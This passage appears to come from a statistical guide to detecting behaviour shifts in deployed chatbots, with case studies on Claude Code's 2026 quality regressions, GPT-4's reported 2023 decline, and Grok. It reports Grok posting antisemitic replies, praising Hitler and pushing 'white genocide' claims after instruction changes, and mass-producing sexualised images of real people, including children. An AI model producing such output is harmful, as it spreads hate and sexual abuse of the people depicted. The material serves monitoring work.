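A benchmark can also change between the two runs being compared. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth. Paul Calcraft, an outside AI researcher quoted by VentureBeat, objected that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single result that nobody had repeated. Because the task sets differed, the 15-point fall does not show that the model got worse, but six tasks are too few to rule out a decline of ten points or more.

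### The three changes Anthropic found

On 23 April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction limiting the length of messages | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

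Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model works on a problem before acting. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent, so it made medium the default and told users in a pop-up. Most users left the setting at medium.

The bug came from an attempt to save money for users who returned to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every turn, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the model with hardly any of that record. The bug also kept requests from using the cache, a stored copy of the conversation that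 makes the next request cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits too fast.

The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. It ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

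InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that Laurenzo's symptoms match these causes closely, although Anthropic did not confirm every claim in the report. The dates fit much less well than the symptoms. The length instruction came two weeks after the team's data ended, and the bug overlapped with only the last seven days. Interruptions and self-corrections did rise in those days, as one would expect from a forgetful model. But Anthropic also says that a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which is partly why its engineers struggled to reproduce it. If this was the same display change that hid the reasoning in Laurenzo's logs, the bug may not have affected her team at all.

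The lower effort setting remains a possible explanation for the fall in reads per edit from about 3 in late February to 2 in March, if the team was using the default. However, Vanik wrote in bcherny's Hacker News thread that the trouble persisted at maximum effort, and Laurenzo, in a comment that vibecodehq quotes, had found no combination of effort settings that helped. Estimated reasoning length was no lower after 12 March than at the start of the month, which is consistent with their reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes a user outside the team, Microsoft research manager Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort.

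None of the three changes can explain the decline in February. More than three-quarters of the fall in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.0, happened before 4 March. Judging by the available dates, the most likely cause is that "adaptive thinking" became the default for Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which let the model determine how much to reason on each turn. Vanik's high estimates of reasoning length end on 8 February. Cherny named the switch to adaptive thinking as a cause, but Anthropic left it out of its later explanation.

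Some direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Another user sent in five transcripts, and bcherny later commented that every request in them had used high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning. But the user still got poor results after switching it off. Five transcripts chosen by a dissatisfied customer also cannot show how common the problem was, and the February decline remains unexplained.

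### Interrupted time series

The argument so far has relied on comparing dates by eye. The formal version is an interrupted time series, a regression that estimates the trend before a known change, carries it forward, and measures how far the later values depart from it. For the three changes, with t counting days from 30 January, the model is

y_t = a + b·t + [s₁ + g₁(t − 33)]·E_t + [s₂ + g₂(t − 55)]·R_t + [s₃ + g₃(t − 76)]·L_t + e_t

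Here y_t is the day's measurement, such as reads per edit, and a + b·t is the baseline trend. E_t equals 1 on days when the lower effort setting was in force and 0 otherwise. R_t and L_t are defined the same way, R_t for the bug that erased reasoning and L_t for the length instruction. Days 33, 55 and 76 are 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each s is a step, the immediate jump on its date, and each g is a change of slope, the amount by which the effect grows or shrinks per day.

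The last term, e_t, is whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. A team that is deep in a difficult task today will probably still be deep in it tomorrow, so the errors on neighbouring days resemble each other. The usual way to allow for this is

e_t = ρ·e_{t−1} + u_t

where ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, and u_t is fresh noise. If ρ is 0.5, thirty days of data fix an average about as precisely as ten independent days would. An ordinary regression ignores this and reports far too much confidence.

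Intervention analysis, which the statisticians George Box and George Tiao introduced in 1975, combines correlated errors with effects that can build up or fade:

effect_t = δ·effect_{t−1} + ω·D_t

D_t is 1 while the change is in force. With δ = 0, the effect is a step of size ω. With δ = 0.8 and ω = 1, the effect is 1.0 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, and it levels off at 5. A gradual effect suits the bug, which reached a session only after the session had been idle for an hour. It also suits any change that spreads as users update their software.

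The choice of baseline trend determines even the direction of the estimated effect of lowering the effort setting. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first five weekly values of reads per edit predicts 0.9 for the week of 9 March. The actual value was 2.2, so with this baseline the change would appear to have more than doubled reads per edit. Without the first value, which covers only three days, the prediction is 1.6. An analyst who thinks the decline ended in mid-February, and so uses the average of the next two weeks, would predict 3.0 and find a fall of about a quarter. Five weeks of data are too few to show which baseline is right.

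### Overlapping changes

Laurenzo's logs cover 33 days before the effort change, 22 days with that change alone, and 7 days with both the change and the bug. No day has the bug alone, so the only way to estimate the bug's effect is to compare the last 7 days with the 22 before them.

If both effects were pure steps and the days were independent, that comparison would have a standard error of 0.43 daily standard deviations. Allowing each change its own slope raises it to 0.81, because a slow worsening after 4 March and a sudden one on 26 March fit the data almost equally well. The bug would then have to move the measurement by 2.3 daily standard deviations, instead of 1.2, for the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correlated errors make detection even harder.

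Anthropic had longer records and far more users, but the changes overlapped in its data too. The bug was active without the lower effort setting for only three days, from 7 to 9 April. The length instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so dates alone could not separate their effects. There were also many other possible causes, as the changelog lists ten releases between 10 and 18 April alone.

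One way to deal with confounding events is staggered exposure, in which different groups get a change at different times. Anthropic staggered its changes to the effort setting, perhaps without intending an experiment. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a release note from early March, announces medium effort for Max and Team subscribers. The 7 April note, NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, reports a return to high effort for Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud customers, but does not mention Pro or Max. Those subscribers got high effort back only on 22 April, according to the date in claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026). Anthropic's explanation gives 7 April as the single end date and so omits this gap.

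From 7 to 15 April, Team users had high effort and Max users had medium, while both groups were exposed to the bug until it was fixed on the 10th. If the gap between them widened on 7 April, the effort setting is the likely explanation. This assumes that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, that the bug affected them equally, and that few Max users had already raised the setting themselves. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wide release, and both create similar comparisons.

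Difference-in-differences, which the previous section applied to users who update early, can also use API traffic as the control:

effect = (Claude Code after − Claude Code before) − (API after − API before)

This comparison also assumes parallel movement. An analyst can check whether the two series moved together before 4 March, but that does not guarantee they would have continued to do so. Running the same tasks through both is safer than comparing whatever users send.

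The control must also be unaffected by the change. Claude Code sends its requests through the API, so the analyst must remove those requests from the API traffic. If unhappy Claude Code users switch to calling the model directly, they bring their harder tasks with them and distort the comparison. The method would miss any fault in the model itself, because the fault would affect both groups. It also cannot separate the effort setting from the bug, since both affected Claude Code but not the API. Outside tests that send requests to API endpoints would have missed all three causes, because none of them affected the API.

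Engineers who control the system can remove one change at a time and rerun the same tests. Anthropic identified the length instruction this way, by deleting lines from Claude Code's instructions one by one. One evaluation showed the 3% drop from that instruction on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers didn't need to adjust statistically for the new model, because they could test each model with and without the line.

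Removing an instruction shows its effect on real work only if the test tasks resemble that work, and detecting an effect this small takes many tasks. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 scored tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic did not publish how many tasks it used. A drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, though finding it on two models makes that less likely. Removal also measures a change's effect in the presence of the others. Anthropic found that this instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it alone to the old prompt might have done nothing. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions.

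Outsiders who have only the dates of changes can still run the same analysis on placebo dates, when nothing relevant changed. If the effects on those dates are as large as the effect on the real date, the real effect is not convincing. In Laurenzo's data, reads per edit averaged 3.0 in the two full weeks before the week of 4 March and 1.95 in the two after it, a fall of 35%. The same comparison around 16 February, when none of Anthropic's three changes was in force, gives a fall from 5.75 to 3.0, or 48%. So a drop as large as the one in March could occur in this team's logs without the lower effort setting. The test assumes that nothing relevant happened around the placebo date and that the noise was similar around both dates. The first assumption is doubtful here because adaptive thinking had arrived a week earlier. With a longer history, an analyst would rank the real date's effect against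 those of dozens of placebo dates.

### Treating a known shock

On 26 March, the day the bug shipped, Anthropic also announced that Free, Pro and Max subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at peak times. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic staff expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. An analyst tracking complaints about usage limits would have expected them to rise from that date and treated the announcement as a known cause.

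Suppose subscribers normally made 10 such complaints a day per 10,000, and that the new limits added six and the bug four, for a total of 20. Each of the analyst's three options can hide the bug.

Excluding the period, which means ignoring the data until the disturbance has passed, suits a brief incident such as an outage. With a two-week exclusion, monitoring would have resumed on 9 April, one day before Anthropic fixed the bug. A one-week exclusion after the launch of Opus 4.7 would have removed all the data from the time the length instruction was in force.

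The analyst can instead model the shock by adding a step on 26 March to the regression. This keeps the data from the following days, but the estimated step is 10 rather than six because it includes the effect of the bug as well as that of the limits. The remaining errors look normal, so they trigger no alarm. Only the size of the step could reveal the bug, and only if the analyst had predicted beforehand how large the limits alone would make it. The company's 7% estimate could have supplied a rough prediction. For shocks that recur, such as public holidays, earlier occurrences supply a better one.

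A new baseline suits a permanent, intended change, because the old level no longer applies. But a baseline built from the fortnight after 26 March would treat 20 complaints a day as normal, including those caused by the bug. The chart would then raise no alarm until 10 April, when complaints fell to 16 a day and a two-sided test might flag an unexplained improvement. Comparing the new baseline with the old one before adopting it would at least require someone to explain the full rise of 10 complaints a day.

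These methods cannot divide one jump between two causes that start together, whatever their settings. Separating the causes requires a group that only one of them reached. The new limits did not apply to Team and Enterprise customers, so a rise of four among them would have pointed to a cause other than the limits, provided that the bug affected them as it did other subscribers. A fixed probe could have isolated the bug more directly, because changes in usage limits would not affect the model's answers. The probe could be a scripted session that pauses for more than an hour, resumes, and asks the model over several turns why it made its earlier edits.

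## GPT-4 in 2023: a reported decline and a supposed December effect

By July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, many users were convinced that the model had got worse. That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions, and many readers took the results as proof of a decline.

### A test made only of prime numbers

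The most quoted result came from asking GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, figures repeated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without checking anything. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The drop in accuracy therefore reflected a change in the default answer rather than a loss of ability.

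Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision that October. Their results for each type of number show how far the verdict depends on the composition of the test set:

| Test set | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% prime) | 73% | 89% |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% |

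The third row is a weighted average of the first and last rows. On randomly drawn numbers, the June version would have looked much better than the March version.

The balanced test still shows an apparent loss, from 84% to 51%. But about two-thirds of the composites in this range end in an even digit or a 5, so someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removes about 95% of them. On the hard ones that remained, the March version did no better than guessing.

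By June, the model had clearly stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. On a second arithmetic task, accuracy with that instruction fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the June version was no worse when neither was told to reason.

A similar problem affected the programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed. A customer's software would still have failed if it ran the replies directly. AI as Normal Technology also points out that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model keeps the underlying capability.

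The study therefore did find behaviour shifts, and some were far larger than random variation. GPT-3.5, an older model, changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0% of answers. But accuracy on an unbalanced test set was a poor measure of what had changed. Reporting results separately for primes and composites would have revealed the new default answer immediately.

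### The December hypothesis

In November 2023 users began complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving brief answers or telling people to fill in the rest themselves. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) posted that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was unintentional. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI also said that such a change may affect only a subset of prompts, which makes it hard to detect.

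Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. A real December effect could arise because users ask different things as term ends and holidays begin, or because the system itself responds differently, for instance to the date in its instructions. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the second possibility by repeatedly sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request, changing only whether the instructions gave the month as May or December. Willison reproduces his results, in which 477 replies for each month had a mean length of 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ on a t-test, the standard comparison of two means.

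Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, wrote in a post quoted by Science Times (2023) that he could not reproduce the difference "at N=240". He also objected that the t-test was invalid because reply lengths do not follow a normal distribution. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he found no difference with a test suited to such data.

The objection is weaker than it sounds. A t-test needs the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of 477 replies usually are, even when single replies are not. The failed replication matters more, and its weight depends on its size. If Lynch's test was two-sided, his p-value means that the difference of 212 characters was about 5.2 standard errors. The standard deviation of a single reply was then about 630 characters, and a comparison with n replies per month has a standard error of

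630 × √(2/n)

"N=240" could mean 240 replies per month or 240 altogether. The chance of a significant result at the 5% level is as follows.

| Replies per month | Standard error | If the true difference is 212 | If it is 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 58 characters | 96% | 45% |
| 120 | 81 characters | 74% | 26% |

With a sample of 240 per month, Arawjo would almost certainly have found an effect as large as Lynch's, so his failure to find one counts heavily against it. With 120, he would have missed it about one time in four. With either sample, he could easily have missed an effect half as large, and the real effect may be smaller than Lynch's because first reports of surprising effects are often exaggerated. TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* mentions one successful reproduction but gives no numbers.

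Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the March–June comparison, told CIO Dive that such a small difference could be due to chance. If the replies were independent, a p-value that low makes chance a poor explanation. A better reason for doubt is that Lynch reported no placebo comparison, such as May against June, which might have shown a gap of the same size.

The hypothesis also fits the complaints poorly, because they began in November, soon after an update and before the date in the instructions had reached December. Fortune (2024) reported that by early February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy.

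### Later tests of dates in the instructions

Two studies from 2026 supply the missing comparisons, though neither includes GPT-4 Turbo and both mainly measure accuracy. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models every date of 2024 in turn. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. These are the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary dates would differ by less.

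Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions showed no seasonal pattern. The median correlation between accuracy and the day of the year was 0.02. That alone would not rule out a winter dip, because winter falls at both ends of the calendar year. Comparing models gives stronger evidence. If models had learned a winter dip from human writing, they should do badly on the same dates. But two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, close to the 50% expected by chance.

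Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models under random dates from 2024 to 2026. Changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the overall score typically moved by only 2.3 points because most switches cancelled out. The Llama models responded most to the month, while Mistral's model and OpenAI's gpt-oss responded most to the year. The difference Lynch found between two instructions may therefore be real, but of a kind that many pairs of dates would produce.

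If the service inserts today's date, the model receives a different input each day even when the analyst sends the same probe. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of answers. Analysts who run the model themselves can fix the date, but others can only measure how much the results vary on days when nothing else has changed.

### Looking for rhythms in the system

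Server load is the other plausible source of seasonality in the system, because a provider might save computation at busy times in ways that make answers worse. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths, they attributed about 20% of the variation in the ten-reply averages to daily and weekly rhythms.

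The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The paper tested about 87 frequencies at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce four or five significant peaks. It found six, none of them at 24 hours. It attributes the missing daily peak to a daily rhythm that changes over the week, but such a rhythm should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, and the paper found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. The total variation also leaves little room for any rhythm. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent replies should have one of 0.082, and the published figures imply about 0.083 for the actual series.

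A smaller test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same task for five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but the quality of the results stayed about the same.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 pass-or-fail tests on 16 models over two weeks in August 2026, most of them daily. Scores fluctuated and close rivals swapped places, but no model showed a trend. *GardenBench* suggests that models may be improving and degrading after release. Chance alone could explain the fluctuations and swaps, because with 100 tests it can give a daily score a standard deviation of up to about 4 points, and the top two models were one point apart. The two DeepSeek models, which fluctuated most, took only the 35 text-based tests.

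Repeated questioning can nevertheless find real shifts. Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days that autumn. Mistral's average score for past presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 on the day its interface changed, and stayed down. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a different date when asked how recent its knowledge was. Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five days and then returned to normal. A provider can thus keep a model's name while the service behind it changes, so the lack of an announced update is weak evidence that users imagined a change.

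Vasilyev also shuffled the order of the policies each day but used the same order for both runs within a day. On a scale from −5 to +5, answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. Another 24 days between runs usually increased the difference by only 0.06 to 0.14 points. He attributes the first increase mostly to the shuffling. A probe meant to detect small shifts should keep its questions in the same order.

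### When people use chatbots

Seasonal variation in what users ask is much better established. OpenAI reports that US prompts about classwork and homework peak above 460 million a week during the school year and fall by roughly 60% in summer, though they stay above 180 million. It says they also rise on Sunday evenings.

Data from OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many companies' models, show a similar pattern. Use of OpenAI's models peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May 2025, according to Futurism, and averaged 36.7 billion a day in June, according to Sherwood News (2025). Use rose again in September. School holidays are a natural explanation, but these figures come from one platform, and a few large customers could move them. TechRadar reports that GPT-4.1 Mini alone accounted for 26.9 billion tokens on 18 September.

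Usage patterns also differ between services with similar users, so an operator cannot safely borrow a seasonal pattern from another service. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used the study assistant Syntea most around 11 a.m. and most on Tuesdays. The computer science students in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) used their assistants heavily from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), four optional course chatbots each received between 41% and 60% of their semester's use in one week, while students with an unrestricted chatbot spread their use over the term.

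### Removing a weekly pattern

Seasonal adjustment estimates the repeating part of a series and subtracts it, so that a change-point test can work on what is left. The simplest method compares each hour with the same hour last week:

d_t = y_t − y_{t−168}

Here y_t is the measurement in hour t, and a week has 168 hours. With daily data, the lag is 7. Any pattern that repeats exactly every week cancels out. But d_t contains the noise of two measurements, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large as a single measurement's. A one-day fault also appears twice, the second time a week later with the opposite sign.

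A regression can use the whole history instead of one earlier week. For daily data it takes the form

y_t = a + b·t + Σ_j [α_j sin(2πjt/7) + β_j cos(2πjt/7)] + e_t

Each sine and cosine pair adds a wave to the straight-line trend. The wave repeats j times a week, and the pair's two coefficients set its height and timing. Three pairs can reproduce any weekly pattern in daily data. With hourly data, the analyst replaces 7 with 168 and chooses how many pairs to include. A few pairs give a smooth curve, and more pairs can fit sharper changes, such as a sudden rise at nine in the morning.

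The third method is STL, short for seasonal-trend decomposition using loess, which Robert Cleveland and colleagues published in 1990 and which Meta's FBDetect also uses. It splits the series into three parts:

y_t = trend_t + season_t + remainder_t

Loess is a way of smoothing that fits a short line or curve around each point and gives nearby points the most weight. For a weekly pattern in daily data, STL works as follows:

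1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend, which is zero at the start.
2. Smooth all the Mondays as one series, all the Tuesdays as another, and so on. This gives a first estimate of the season.
3. Remove any slow drift from that estimate, so that it contains only the weekly pattern.
4. Subtract the season from the original data and smooth the result to get a new trend.
5. Repeat until the estimates settle. Whatever remains after subtracting trend and season is the remainder.

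A robust version gives less weight to days with large remainders, so one outage does not distort the pattern. To find a lasting shift, the analyst should test the trend and remainder together, because the trend absorbs much of the shift.

Consider again the chatbot that refuses 2.0% of requests on average. Suppose that the usual rate is 2.1% from Monday to Thursday, 2.0% on Friday and 1.8% at the weekend. Subtracting the average gives seasonal values of +0.1, 0 and −0.2. On a Saturday, edited instructions raise the rate by 0.2 points for good. Without noise, the operator would see this:

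| Day | Observed | Seasonal value | Adjusted | Change from last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Saturday (instructions edited) | 2.0% | −0.2 | 2.2% | +0.2 |
| Sunday | 2.0% | −0.2 | 2.2% | +0.2 |
| Monday to Thursday | 2.3% | +0.1 | 2.2% | +0.2 |
| Friday | 2.2% | 0 | 2.2% | +0.2 |
| Saturday | 2.0% | −0.2 | 2.2% | 0 |

The observed rate looks normal on the first weekend. With the earlier settings (k = 0.5, h = 5, and a daily standard deviation of 0.14 points), a CUSUM on the observed rate raises an alarm on Thursday. It was last at zero on Sunday, so an engineer would look for a change made on Monday. A CUSUM on the adjusted rate also raises an alarm on Thursday, but it correctly dates the change to Saturday. A CUSUM on the week-on-week changes would on average miss the shift, because it reaches only about 3.6 before the second Saturday, when the previous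 week's figure already includes the shift and the difference returns to zero.

### Where seasonal adjustment fails

A couple of months of data is enough to estimate a weekly pattern, but a yearly pattern needs at least two years of stable history, which includes only two Decembers. GPT-4 was nine months old when people proposed a winter effect, so no record of its past behaviour could have confirmed or refuted one. Changing the date in its instructions was therefore a sensible experiment.

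Few AI services stay stable for two years. Fast growth makes nearly every week-on-week change positive and can hide a seasonal fall. If use per customer fell by 60% over a twelve-week summer while the number of customers grew by 8% a week, total use would end about where it began. Taking logarithms of counts helps because seasonal swings usually grow in proportion to the service, but it doesn't help when new customers ask different things and so have a different seasonal pattern.

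Some holidays change date from year to year. Easter fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026, so a model based on the day of the year would place the 2026 lull two weeks too late. Exam weeks also differ between universities and countries. A regression can treat each holiday as a known shock, but only if the data include several past examples. Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier is misleading both on the holiday and seven days later.

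A flexible seasonal model can also absorb the shift it is meant to help detect. If the expected value for each weekday moves 30% of the way towards the latest observation every week, a lasting rise of 0.2 points looks like a rise of 0.07 after three weeks. The problem is worse for a yearly model that fits a separate value for every month from only one year of data. Fitted to GPT-4's first year, such a model would have included any fault in December 2023 in its normal value for December and predicted its return in 2024.

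To avoid mistaking a real shift for a seasonal one, analysts usually estimate the seasonal pattern from the baseline period alone and hold it fixed while testing new data. They can also add an artificial shift of known size to old data and measure how much of it remains after the adjustment. If the adjustment removes half of the artificial shift, it would also remove half of a real one.

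## Grok, 2025 and 2026: changed instructions and a surge of requests

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Anyone can tag it in a post, and it replies publicly. Its harmful output jumped several times in 2025 after its instructions changed, and again around New Year 2026, when requests to undress people in photographs surged. The two kinds of jump would look alike on a chart of harmful posts.

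### Changed instructions in 2025

In February 2025 users noticed a line in Grok's published instructions telling it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added the line without approval. Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, but did not say how long it had been in place.

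In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's statement that the change bypassed its normal review.

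The July 2025 episode is the best documented. According to xAI (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI switched it off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update. The language model had not changed. Engineers removed instructions and reran tests to trace the behaviour to three lines. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to repeat hate speech already in the thread.

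That may not be the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed its published instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The two changes came days apart, so researchers cannot separate their effects using public posts.

A single reply from the May episode is strong evidence of a behaviour shift. A user asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim. Grok's probability of answering that question that way must have been close to zero before, so a change in what users were asking cannot explain the reply.

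The July evidence is more mixed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, but Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI also said it switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage". Users had evidently started provoking it, so a count of hateful replies reflects their requests as well as the new instructions.

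The largest public dataset contains little trace of the episode. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025. Their toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and none as an identity attack. In July they sampled about 150 conversations every six hours, or only about 400 over the 16 hours of the episode. xAI was also deleting the offending posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported at the time. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because of these deletions.

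The New York Times measured propensity more directly. It put the same 41 political questions to versions of Grok that it recreated from xAI's dated instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. User traffic cannot account for this, because the questions stayed the same. An average score would have understated the change, since the opposite movements partly cancel. But the test isolates the effect of the instructions only on standalone questions, and much of the July trouble arose in hostile threads.

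The episode also affected later answers. According to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison, the newer Grok 4 gave bad answers when asked for its surname because it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". A system that searches the web can thus change its answer to the same question because of new posts online.

### The image surge

In the spring of 2025, people mostly used Grok to look things up. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 requests from March to May and found that 54.4% sought information or asked whether something was true. Only 0.4% were harassment, and the published shares imply that at most 18% were for image generation. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that at least a quarter asked for images.

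According to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), requests to undress people had escalated throughout December. The Independent reported that on 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photos. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

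That is a 14-fold rise, and it must be largely due to an increase in requests. Since Grok cannot carry out more than 100% of requests, higher compliance alone could explain the rise only if it had previously carried out 7% of image requests or fewer. This is implausible, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. The problem was also months old. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X".

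Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and scaled the result up to all 4.6 million images from the 11 days it studied. Bouchaud's sample is the earliest.

| Estimate | Period | Images classified | What counted | Share |
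|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

Most of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from the definitions. Chance cannot explain it, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error below one percentage point. TechSpot (2026) reports an even higher estimate of 85% by the researcher Genevieve Oh. CCDH's total of about three million sexualised images, given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, is therefore precise for its own definition, but a narrower definition gives a much lower total. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less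 precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these counts measures propensity, because they leave out the requests Grok refused. CCDH did not examine the prompts, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

### When the restrictions took effect

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes this rule as covering all users in all countries. The separate Grok app and website continued to produce sexual images.

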